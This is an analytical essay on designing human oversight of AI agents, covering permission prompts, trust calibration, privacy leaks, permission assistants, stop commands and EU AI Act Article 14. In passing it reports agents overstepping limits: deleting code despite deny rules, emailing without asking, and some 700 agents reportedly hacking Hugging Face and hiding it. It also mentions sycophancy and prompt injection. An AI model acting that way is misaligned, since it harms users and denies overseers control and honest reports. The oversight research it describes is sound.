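Many users have arranged not to see the requests. A quarter of sessions start in a mode that skips them, and 62 per cent of users have either used that mode or told the agent to stop asking about shell commands, which can change or delete almost anything on a computer. Nearly half of active users of the command-line version have written a rule that lets the agent run certain commands without asking. Some of these rules, for example, allow any Python program, which in practice is about as permissive as allowing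 every command, though the user may believe they have approved only one narrow kind of action.

The same people are far more critical of plans, rejecting 39 per cent of those the agent presents for approval. A plan describes the whole job before any work is done, whereas a request for permission may concern one line of code in the middle of it. Some of the rejected plans were probably safe but not what the user wanted, so the figure doesn't measure how many dangers people catch.

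### Beliefs about how accurate the AI is

How closely people check an agent presumably depends on how often they expect it to be right. *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2026) tracked how these expectations changed. The 240 participants worked through ten questions each on grammar, travel plans and pictures. For each question, they either gave their own answer or let a simulated AI answer for them, and then saw whether the AI was right. The researchers fixed its accuracy at 30 per cent for grammar, 60 per cent for travel and 90 per cent for pictures.

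People delegated more when they thought the AI was accurate and less when they were confident in themselves. In an analysis that included both beliefs, a ten-point rise in the AI's expected accuracy, on a scale from 0 to 100, increased the odds of delegating by about 21 per cent, and a ten-point rise in self-confidence reduced them by about 14 per cent.

On average, participants revised their expectations of the AI in the right direction, but only about half as far as they should have under Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a belief with new evidence. Biswas and colleagues asked people in advance how a right or wrong answer would change their minds, and used the replies to calculate the correct change for each person. Suppose someone thinks the AI is right 60 per cent of the time and gives this opinion as much weight as four past answers. One wrong answer should lower the estimate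 by 60 ÷ (4 + 1) = 12 points, to 48 per cent. If they moved only half as far, they would still expect the AI to be right 54 per cent of the time.

Expectations also carried over from one task to the next. Participants who rated the AI ten points higher than others at the end of one task rated it about three points higher at the start of the next. The AI's actual accuracy in the earlier task had no further effect once the analysis included people's beliefs about it.

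Biswas and colleagues treat any carry-over between tasks as irrational. This seems too strict, because participants dealt with the same system throughout, and success at one task can be some evidence of ability at another. But carry-over could mislead them badly here, since a person impressed by the AI's answers about pictures would begin the grammar questions expecting too much of a system that got seven out of ten wrong. Similarly, a traveller whose agent has booked several flights without a mistake may stop reading the emails it writes. Mistaken beliefs about an agent may also last longer than those in the study, because participants saw the correct answer every time and an agent's user rarely does.

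### Checking plans and individual steps

Taking part in an agent's work could help people correct its mistakes and learn when to trust it. *Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) tested both possibilities with 248 people and six simulated tasks, such as booking a return flight and paying $12,000 towards a credit card debt. The agent, which ran on OpenAI's early model GPT-3.5, wrote a plan and then carried it out one step at a time.

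The researchers divided participants into four groups. One group could edit the plan, another could approve, correct or replace each step, a third could do both, and the last had to accept whatever the agent did. Being involved helped people fix flawed plans and wrong steps, so the agent could get better results. But people found it mentally demanding and became less confident in their decisions, and on some tasks their edits made the plan worse.

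Involvement did not improve people's judgement of when to trust the agent. He and colleagues counted trust as well calibrated if a person trusted a fully correct plan or distrusted a flawed one, and applied the same test to the results. They suggest that people can trust a wrong plan because it looks convincing.

Two features of the design make this finding harder to interpret. People who had edited a plan may have trusted it because it was partly their own work. The three tasks with flawed plans were also the three that pilot participants had considered riskier, so someone who distrusted every risky task would have scored well without noticing the flaws. The improvement in results is easier to accept because the researchers compared the agent's actions with a correct sequence.

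### Reviewing what an agent reveals

A plan to pay a bill is either right or wrong, but whether a message reveals too much depends on what its sender wants to keep private. Users might be good at judging this because they know their own wishes best. Zhang, Guo and Li (2024), in *Privacy Leakage Overshadowed by Views of AI*, tested this with 300 people in the United States.

Each participant imagined one of six situations, such as answering their mother's question about work or posting on Facebook about a trip. They wrote a message using invented emails, notes and other records, then compared it with an agent's version and said whether they preferred one or liked both. The researchers did not mention privacy until after this choice. They then listed the sensitive details in the agent's message and asked how harmful it would be to reveal each one.

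In their own messages, people revealed an average of 15.7 per cent of the details they later called harmful. The figure would have risen to 38.4 per cent if everyone who preferred the agent's message had sent it, and to 55.0 per cent if those who liked both messages had also sent the agent's. Zhang and colleagues favour the 55.0 per cent figure because a real agent sends its draft unless the user objects.

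Of the participants, 63.7 per cent said they would rather review an agent's message than let it go out automatically. Yet 48 per cent liked the agent's message at least as much as their own. Reviewing would have given many of them the control they wanted but would not have stopped a disclosure they considered harmful.

These percentages do not show how often agents leak, because the researchers chose only cases in which the agent had revealed every sensitive detail on their list. People may also take more care with their own secrets than with those of an imaginary therapist or book editor. Participants rated the harm after the researchers had explained who could suffer from each disclosure, so some may have changed their minds at that point rather than overlooked something they already cared about. On the other hand, participants had just written their own version and could compare it with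 the agent's. Most users of a real agent would have no such version, because the agent is meant to save them from writing.

Review did work for 85 participants (28.3 per cent), who preferred their own message and gave privacy as a reason. All of them later rated at least one detail as harmful, and 29 pointed out harmful details that the researchers had not listed. Their median trust in the agent fell from 5 to 2 on a seven-point scale. Most of the others judged the messages by qualities such as tone and wording. About a quarter of all participants were not in this group but also preferred their own message, so many of them avoided the leak largely by luck.

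### Control that reassures without protecting

Research on privacy settings had already suggested that control could make people less careful. In 2013, Brandimarte, Acquisti and Loewenstein reported experiments in which people disclosed more sensitive information when they felt they had more control over its release. This became known as the control paradox, because people given control may reveal so much more that they end up more exposed than they would be without it. *The Impact of Shared Information Presentation Time on Users' Privacy-Regulation Behavior* (Zhuang, Sun and colleagues, 2023) cites this work alongside research by Tucker showing that people clicked on personalised advertisements more often when a website gave them more say over their data.

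Zhuang and colleagues then examined a related effect in online studies with 379 people, in which an app made recommendations using information that another app had shared with it. People became more vigilant and more inclined to protect their privacy when the recommendations appeared immediately than when they came after a delay. This reaction was weaker among people who felt more in control. The difference was small and only just statistically significant, but it suggests that a sense of control can make people less alert to a risk as well as more willing to disclose personal information.

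Controls that do nothing can also satisfy people. In a 2018 study of social media feeds, Vaccaro and colleagues found that people were happier with a feed that had settings, whether or not the settings worked. The researchers described the settings as placebos. Users couldn't easily tell whether the settings worked, because it is hard to know whether a feed is showing the right posts. When the results were not what they expected, users often blamed themselves.

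False controls do not always reassure people. In the posture-sensor experiment, promising data settings that did not exist had no reliable effect on people's intention to use the device. However, these participants only read about the settings, whereas the social media users could operate theirs. A control that does nothing is also more dangerous on an agent than on a social media feed. With a useless feed setting, someone at worst sees a dull post, but in one of Yan's cases, "deny" rules failed to stop an agent from deleting a branch of code.

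Helping to design an agent may have a similar effect. In *Co-design of LLM-based preference agents* (Fell, 2026), 12 people in Britain helped design agents to represent their views about home energy use. Participants corrected a written description of themselves, compared the agent's answers with their own in three scenarios, and added to the description when the answers differed too much. Ten of the 12 later strongly agreed that their agent represented their preferences well.

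In a separate survey, the participants and their agents independently answered questions about new scenarios. Some agents took the same side as their owner every time, while at least one nearly always took the opposite side. The agents never chose "neither", expressed stronger opinions than the people did, and gave answers that were much more alike. One question was about charging electric cars more slowly when little renewable power was available. Whenever an agent and its owner disagreed on this, the agent was in favour and the owner against. The owners worried about needing the car in a hurry, while the agents wrote about the benefits for the electricity grid.

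Fell describes the design process as an "overtrust engine". Participants corrected the agent's worst answers during the interview, so they left having seen mostly good ones, and nothing showed them where the agent remained untested. They may also have liked the agent more because they helped make it. A few changed their own opinions after reading the agent's, which improved the match without making the agent better at predicting them.

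Fell points out that the survey isn't a fixed standard, because people's views on unfamiliar energy schemes may change from week to week. This could explain some of the disagreements, but not why the agents were so similar to one another. The study also had no comparison group of people given an agent they hadn't helped design. Helping to design the agent may have caused the overtrust, but participants might have been just as pleased with a ready-made one that wrote well.

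### When supervision catches mistakes

People find more problems when they know what kind to look for. In the message experiment, 15.3 per cent of participants mentioned privacy as a worry about the agent at the start, and 36.7 per cent did so after the researchers pointed out the sensitive details. Guo and colleagues used scenarios from the same collection but asked outright whether each message was acceptable, and their participants were less willing to accept messages that gave more detail or identified someone. Zhuang and colleagues cite a study in which 95 per cent of people reviewed their privacy settings after learning how often apps had accessed their sensitive data, and 58 per cent tightened some settings.

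People who know that an AI can make mistakes may still fail to recognise them. Pochampally and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Virk and Liu in which business users without programming skills often missed serious flaws in an AI's data analysis, even after an explicit warning. Programmers can check an agent's work more easily because they can run its code and see whether it works. Anthropic expects the move from approving an agent's actions to monitoring them to be slower, or to look different, in fields where checking a result takes as much expertise as producing it.

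People can also catch a mistake only if it appears in the material they review. Participants in the plan experiment could see each step and its result, so they could correct a wrong payment or booking. Fell's participants checked their agents just as willingly, but only on scenarios that the agents had already learned to answer. Reading more of those answers would not have shown them the agent's position on electric cars.

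People also seem to give more attention to a few large decisions than to many small ones, which would explain why users of the same coding agent reject so many plans and so few requests for permission. But in the message experiment, each participant reviewed only one message from the agent, at their own pace, and most still overlooked the leak.

Noticing a mistake helps only while the user can still do something about it. The students could see that OpenClaw had sent their emails without asking, but they could not have recalled them if the address had belonged to a real professor.

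## Designing human oversight from these findings

Human oversight covers the arrangements that let a person monitor, approve, correct or stop an AI system. These arrangements must stop harmful actions, and people must also accept them, or they will refuse to use the agent or switch the safeguards off. A design can achieve one of these aims and fail at the other. A stop button may please users even if it does not work, and a bank's spending limit cannot reassure customers who have never heard of it, although it still protects them.

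The aims can also conflict. Wheeler and colleagues cite research on cognitive forcing functions, features that make people think before they accept an AI's advice, for example by asking for their own answer first. These features reduced over-reliance, but people found them less convenient or satisfying, so a company that chose its interface by customer ratings would probably drop them.

### Execution, leadership and final authority

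Wheeler and colleagues describe delegation as a configuration of execution, collaboration, leadership and authority. A designer can therefore decide separately who does the work, who chooses the next step and who can overrule whom. For the trip to Lisbon, the agent could lead by choosing which flights to compare and execute by filling in the forms, while the traveller keeps final authority over payments. On a business trip, the traveller might lead while the employer has final authority over cost. The phrase "human in the loop" fits both arrangements, so users learn little from it about what they can decide.

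Final authority is usually more useful before the agent does the work than after. If an agent presents one finished itinerary ten minutes before the fare expires, the traveller can refuse it but probably won't. Users of Anthropic's coding agent rejected a far larger share of plans than of permission requests, which suggests that the plan is a good point to ask for a decision. But people in the plan experiment sometimes made plans worse by editing them. A cautious design might let users reject a plan or add a condition, such as "no overnight stops", without inviting them to rewrite each step.

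Approval also can't protect people from a fault they can't see. Wheeler and colleagues cite experiments in which AI agents negotiated with one another, and consumers whose agents ran on weaker models got systematically worse deals. A traveller with a weaker agent would see the price it had agreed, but not the lower price a better agent would have obtained.

### Which actions wait for approval

Whether an action should wait depends on how much damage it could do, whether anyone can reverse it and whether it reveals something sensitive. For the Lisbon trip, a designer might sort the agent's actions like this:

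| Action | Likely harm if wrong | Can the traveller undo it? | Arrangement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search for flights | Wasted time | Nothing to undo | Act without asking |
| Reserve a room with free cancellation | A forgotten booking | Yes, until the deadline | Act, then report the deadline |
| Buy a non-refundable ticket | Loss of the fare | No | Ask first |
| Tell the hosts the arrival time | A short wait at the airport | No, but a correction is easy | Act without asking |
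| Explain a delay by mentioning a hospital appointment | Loss of privacy | No | Ask first, or never allow |
| Clear old messages from the inbox | Loss of records | Only if the agent archives them | Archive, never delete |

Whether an agent should ask before acting depends on more than one property of the action. The email about the arrival time is irreversible but nearly harmless, so a designer who cared only about protection would let the agent send it without a preview. The students who used OpenClaw might still object, since all of them remarked on an email that the agent had sent without asking. A design could provide both protection and control by previewing every email at first, then offering to stop the previews after the user has seen a few routine ones.

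Limits should apply to totals as well as single actions. An agent that must ask before spending more than €50 could spend €400 in 20 purchases of €20 without asking. Some limits work better if they block an action instead of asking for approval. Wheeler and colleagues mention an AI agent that ran a small store for a month, priced items below cost and let customers talk it into unwarranted discounts. A minimum price in the payment software would have prevented those sales even if the owner wasn't paying attention and the agent forgot its instructions.

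### Reviewing fewer actions to stop more

Asking users to approve fewer actions can stop more harm, but only if the filter flags enough of the harmful actions and users catch a larger share of them when asked less often. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an agent takes 200 actions, ten of which are harmful. A filter flags 30 actions for approval, including eight of the harmful ones, and the user rejects 75 per cent of those eight, which stops six. If the user has to review all 200 actions, they get tired and reject only 30 per cent of the ten harmful ones, which stops three.

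| Arrangement | Harmful actions the user sees | Share the user rejects | Harmful actions stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approve all 200 | 10 | 30% | 3 |
| Approve the 30 flagged | 8 | 75% | 6 |
| Approve the 30 flagged, with no extra care | 8 | 30% | 2.4 on average |

If the filter finds 80 per cent of harmful actions and the user rejects 75 per cent of those, together they stop six in ten (0.8 × 0.75 = 0.6). Having the user review every action would stop more only if the user caught more than 60 per cent of the harmful ones.

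The filter hides two harmful actions from the user, so by itself it makes protection worse. As the last row of the table shows, it helps only if the shorter list makes people more careful. In this example, they have to reject more than three of the eight harmful actions they see (37.5 per cent) to beat a full review. Designers can't know whether the filter has helped unless they check whether users read the 30 requests.

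Counting the harmful actions stopped also ignores how much harm each would do. Suppose the eight harmful actions that the filter flags would cost €50 each and the two it misses would cost €1,000 each. The filtered review then prevents €300 of harm, while the full review prevents 30 per cent of €2,400, or €720 on average. Filtered review can therefore stop twice as many harmful actions but prevent less harm if the filter misses the expensive ones. This is a reason to make the agent always ask about certain actions, such as large payments, even if the filter doesn't flag them.

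A third option is to block all 30 flagged actions automatically. That would stop eight harmful actions, two more than asking the user, but it would also stop 22 harmless ones. Asking the user makes sense when it matters that the harmless actions go through. If the agent can easily reach the same goal another way, blocking may be better than asking.

No experiment described so far has measured all these rates for one agent, but rates from two of them allow a rough estimate. The group-chat detector caught 84 per cent of leaks, and Anthropic's testers refused the dangerous command about 17 per cent of the time early in a session but only 5 per cent after 50 or more requests. If a filter caught 84 per cent of dangerous commands and kept people as alert as the testers were early in a session, they would stop about 14 per cent of the commands instead of 5 per cent. That is nearly three times as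 many, but about 86 per cent would still go through.

### What data the agent can reach

An agent can't reveal information it never had, so limits on access protect users even when nobody is monitoring the agent. Phones apply such limits by asking for permission when someone installs an app or when the app first requests data such as their location. Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*, argue that neither method suits agents. Nobody knows at installation what data an agent will need, because it works out its steps as it goes. One task may also require so many pieces of data that asking about each would defeat the purpose of delegating.

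Developers often give agents access to everything, which creates a security problem. A malicious tool or file can contain instructions that the agent follows, which is called prompt injection. Ordinary faults can have a similar effect, such as a booking tool requesting a passport number for a domestic flight. Some data has a safe substitute. A traveller can type in a departure city instead of sharing their location, and Wu and colleagues suggest that a made-up value could sometimes replace a detail such as a child's name.

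For the data an agent does need, Wu and colleagues propose a permission assistant that learns from a user's past decisions and answers later requests on the user's behalf. To find out whether such decisions are predictable, they first recruited 205 people in the United States for a vignette study, in which participants respond to short invented scenarios. They asked participants to imagine training a personal assistant of the future.

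Each participant answered 20 questions about sharing data for tasks such as retrieving tax details. For each piece of data, they could always share it, share it this time but be asked again, refuse this time but be asked again, or never share it. Five of the questions included data the task did not need, and every question carried a warning that this might happen.

Participants chose "always share" in 55.6 per cent of decisions about entertainment but only 22.2 per cent of those about finance. Their choices also varied by data source within the same area of life. For travel, they gave this standing permission in 43.9 per cent of decisions about a calendar and 17.8 per cent of those about cloud storage, where the agent would look for documents such as passport scans. Older participants gave standing permission less often and people who used AI more gave it more often, while men and women hardly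 differed.

People were most consistent within the areas of life where a mistake would usually matter least. About 85 per cent either allowed every request about entertainment or refused them all, and a similar share did so for smart-home devices. Only 32 to 44 per cent did so for shopping, finance and travel.

Participants were also poor judges of what data an agent needed. None made the appropriate choice for every piece of data, and only 18.7 per cent did so for at least 90 per cent of the pieces. When they wrongly believed that a task needed a piece of data, they shared it 78 per cent of the time. When they correctly recognised that it was unnecessary, they still shared it 38 per cent of the time.

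Requests for unnecessary data made some people more careful. The share of participants who never chose "never share" fell from 32 per cent on the ordinary questions to 21.2 per cent on those that included unnecessary data. The share who never chose "always share" rose from 17.2 to 25.6 per cent. That rise is weaker evidence, because only five questions included unnecessary data, which gave participants fewer chances to choose "always share".

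### How well the permission assistant predicted choices

The permission assistant combines two methods. A language model, OpenAI's o3-mini, receives a description of the user, their attitudes to privacy and AI, and their past decisions. A second program finds people who made similar decisions and passes on what they chose, much as a streaming service recommends films. Wu and colleagues tested the combination on 7,563 decisions from 181 participants, using only questions it had not seen for that person.

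The assistant predicted 85.1 per cent of the decisions correctly. But people had agreed to share in 5,244 cases, so a program that granted every request would have been right 69.3 per cent of the time. For someone with no recorded decisions, the assistant was right 66.9 per cent of the time, slightly less often than that program. Decisions from one to four earlier questions raised its accuracy to 77.7 per cent. Accuracy alone is a poor measure here, because the program that granted every request would also have shared all the data that people wanted to withhold.

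Wrongly granting a request is harder to undo than wrongly refusing one. The assistant would have granted 15.2 per cent of the requests that people refused, and refused 14.8 per cent of those they granted. Given the study's mix of answers, that is about five false grants and ten false refusals in every 100 requests. A false refusal may stop the agent from booking the hotel, but the traveller can correct it. Revoking a false grant does not take back information that someone has already received against the traveller's wishes.

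Errors also clustered in certain areas and among certain people. For finance, the assistant refused 28.3 per cent of the requests that people would have granted. For social tasks, it granted 23.3 per cent of the requests that people would have refused. More than a third of users would have had no false grants. But among the fifth of users it predicted worst, average accuracy was 69.7 per cent, and for one person whose choices varied widely it was 49 per cent. A company that advertised the overall accuracy would mislead these users.

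Wu and colleagues suggest that the assistant should decide only when it is confident and ask the user otherwise. With a strict confidence threshold, it handled only 25.9 per cent of requests but was right on 94.4 per cent of those. Out of 100 requests, it would handle about 26, make one or two mistakes and leave 74 to the user, so it would save the user much less work than one might expect from its accuracy. A designer could choose a looser threshold for film preferences than for bank details.

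### Predicting consent and obtaining it

Critics can object that even a perfect prediction isn't consent, because it is only evidence of what a person would have said and doesn't give permission. A neighbour who correctly predicts that someone would lend them a car still has to ask before taking it. The objection is stronger when the prediction relies on other people's choices, because a stranger's willingness to share a passport number then helps decide whether the user's is shared.

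Supporters can reply that people often consent to an arrangement instead of to each act within it. An executive who tells a human assistant to "handle the usual requests" has authorised decisions they will never see. Someone who switches on a permission assistant has done something similar, if they know roughly how often it errs and can overrule it. Approving each request may also be less meaningful than it looks, because many people approve requests out of habit.

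This reply works only for decisions the user meant to hand over. In the vignette study, when the data was necessary for the task, participants chose "always" or "never" in only about 45 per cent of decisions on average. In the rest, they wanted the assistant to ask them next time. Wu and colleagues reasonably left these answers out when they trained and tested the predictor, because the answers contain no lasting rule to learn. But a deployed assistant that decided such cases by itself would override an explicit request to be asked. The reported accuracy also doesn't cover these cases, where people may have been least certain.

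The researchers scored the assistant on whether it matched people's choices, but people often shared more than the task required, so an assistant that matched them perfectly would over-share too. A better design would first remove data that the task doesn't need, then predict the user's preference only for what remains.

### Interrupting and undoing

A user needs a stop command that travels through a separate channel from the agent's other instructions, because an agent that is ignoring those may also ignore a typed "stop". The software that runs the agent should be able to cut off its access to payments, email and files without the agent's cooperation. The stop command also has to reach any other agents that have been given part of the work.

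An agent has to plan for how an action could be undone before taking it. It can archive messages instead of deleting them, hold an email for a minute before sending it, or reserve a refundable room while the traveller thinks. These measures protect someone who approved an action too quickly, which a confirmation box cannot do. They usually have little downside, although a fare may rise while the agent waits.

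Companies can also train models to accept interruption. In September 2026 Microsoft published a draft Humanist AI Code of Conduct for its own models. *Microsoft sets out humanist AI code* (Gibson, 2026) reports that under the draft, models must not resist correction, modification or complete shutdown by authorised people. Any agents they delegate work to must follow safety limits at least as strict and obey shutdown instructions. According to *Microsoft drafts code of conduct to keep its AI under human control* (BNN Bloomberg, 2026), the draft would also count any violation of the code as a failure. An agent that ignored a stop command would therefore have failed at its task, even if it went on to book the perfect flight.

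That last rule addresses a weakness in how people judge agents, since a user who gets the right flight may not care how the agent got it. But the draft only describes how Microsoft wants its models to behave, and training can make a model more likely to stop without guaranteeing that it will. Only the surrounding software can guarantee that. Microsoft opened the draft to six weeks of public comment and plans to use a revised version to guide model development from 2027.

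The word "authorised" also leaves unclear whether an ordinary customer can stop an agent that a business has deployed. The draft's chain of command doesn't by itself establish that they can. It puts the core rules above a user's preferences and requires models to keep within the bounds set by operators, such as a business that builds a product on them. This protects the public from a user who wants help with a cyberattack. Microsoft asked for comments on points including whether the AI should respect a user's boundaries, BNN Bloomberg reports.

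### Describing the role

A description of an agent's role should tell people what it can do without asking them. "This agent can spend up to €400 and email your contacts without asking" is more useful than "your travel partner". In the experiments on role framing, the label "servant" made people rate highly autonomous products more favourably, although the products were no less autonomous. Designers could use that label to increase acceptance, but it does not protect users and may lead them to check less.

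An AI agent's manner needs as much care as its label. Wheeler and colleagues cite research finding that training language models to be warmer and more empathetic made them less reliable and more likely to tell people what they wanted to hear, especially with vulnerable users. Giving an agent a friendlier personality may therefore change how well it works as well as how people feel about it, so companies that do this should retest its accuracy.

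The agent should also tell the people it writes to, such as the hosts in Lisbon, whether the traveller has approved the message.

### Testing felt and actual control

A good test measures perceived control by questionnaire and actual control by planting errors. Researchers could give people a working agent in a copy of an email and travel account, assign them at random to different designs, and make the agent attempt a few harmful actions. It might book travel for the wrong date, exceed the budget or tell a colleague about a medical appointment. The researchers would record which errors each person noticed, tried to stop and succeeded in stopping. Before revealing the errors, they would ask people how much control they felt they had, since knowing about the errors would change the answer.

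The planted errors should be about as rare as real ones. Someone who has found three mistakes in ten minutes will look harder for a fourth, and the test will make the design look safer than it is. When errors are rare, the test needs many participants. If each person meets one planted error and 30 per cent catch it, a group of 100 gives a margin of error of about nine percentage points. Researchers would need roughly 160 people per design to reliably detect an improvement from 30 to 45 per cent.

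They should also separate what the user stopped from what the software stopped. A bank's spending limit can make a design safe while giving the user no control at all. Invented results for two designs show why a single score would mislead:

| Measure | Design A | Design B |
|---|---|---|
| Perceived control, from 1 to 7 | 6.1 | 5.0 |
| Planted errors stopped by users | 30% | 45% |
| Planted errors stopped by software | 0% | 30% |
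| Harmless actions refused by users | 2% | 6% |

People would probably prefer Design A, which lets through 70 per cent of the errors. Design B lets through 25 per cent but interferes with more of the agent's useful work. A company that published only the questionnaire results would choose the more dangerous product. If it published only the error rates, it might not foresee that customers would switch off its safeguards.

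The stop button needs its own test. Researchers can have people press it during a task and record how long the agent takes to halt, what it does in the meantime and what state it leaves behind. They could also give some participants a button that does nothing, in an account where no harm is possible, and tell them afterwards. If both groups report the same level of control, the questionnaire can't be used to distinguish a working button from a fake one.

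### What Article 14 asks for

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. High-risk uses include screening job applicants, judging whether someone should get credit and deciding who receives certain public benefits. The requirement would therefore apply to an agent that rejected job candidates, but normally not to a personal agent that books flights.

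Oversight must aim to prevent or reduce risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, and it must be proportionate to the system's risks, autonomy and setting. The people in charge must be able to understand the system's abilities and limits, notice when it behaves abnormally and interpret its output correctly. They must be able to decide against using it, override or reverse its output, and halt it in a safe state with a stop button or similar procedure. They must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output.

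Making overseers aware of automation bias, as Article 14 envisages, is a weak remedy. The business users missed flaws in an AI's analysis despite a warning. Article 14 sets no minimum share of errors that overseers must catch, so a provider could supply a warning, a training course and a stop button and still have reviewers who approve nearly everything. Tests with planted errors would show whether the oversight is effective, as the article requires it to be.

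For systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other physical features, the article also generally requires at least two competent people to verify a match separately before anyone acts on it. If each reviewer independently caught 30 per cent of false matches, together they would catch 51 per cent, because both would miss 0.7 × 0.7 = 49 per cent. The gain would be smaller if one reviewer relied on the other to be careful.

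Under the EU AI Act as adopted in 2024, Article 14 on human oversight was to apply from 2 August 2026 to the high-risk uses the Act lists, and from 2 August 2027 to AI in products that other EU safety laws cover, such as medical devices. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 at the latest. The dates in force are in the amended text.

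### Whether to rely on users at all

The case against making individual users responsible for safety is strong. Users tire, can't judge work that exceeds their expertise, and see only their own agent. Some harms are also too fast or too large for them to manage. BNN Bloomberg reports that in July 2026 about 700 OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and sometimes tried to hide what they had done. A person couldn't keep up with 700 agents even with confirmation boxes, and can't inspect actions that an agent conceals.

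Users may also want the harmful action. A firm may welcome an algorithm that keeps prices high, and a person who gives an AI a vague goal may profit when it lies. Giving these users more control doesn't protect the firm's customers or the people the AI deceives. A company that asks users to approve every step can also blame them for whatever goes wrong, even errors they had no realistic chance of spotting. Critics conclude that providers, auditors and regulators should be responsible for safety, as they are for aircraft and medicines, which passengers and patients aren't expected to inspect.

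Outside monitoring and user control serve different purposes. A provider that watches many agents can notice that hundreds of them are attacking the same website, which no single user could see. But it can't know that one traveller would happily tell their hosts about a hospital appointment while another would be mortified, and it can't consent for either of them. An agent can also fail a user without doing anything unsafe or illegal, for example by booking a reasonably priced flight when the traveller wanted to take the train.

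Monitoring also has drawbacks. An outside monitor may need to read messages the user wants to keep private to check what an agent reveals, and a provider that monitors its own product has a reason to play down what it finds. Running checks on the user's device, or keeping records that an auditor can open only after an incident, would limit how much the monitor sees but make it harder to spot patterns across users.

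Users and monitors will sometimes disagree. If a monitor blocks a payment as suspicious but the traveller confirms that they want to make it, the payment should usually go through, because it is their money. But the traveller's approval should make no difference if they ask the agent to break into the hotel's booking system.
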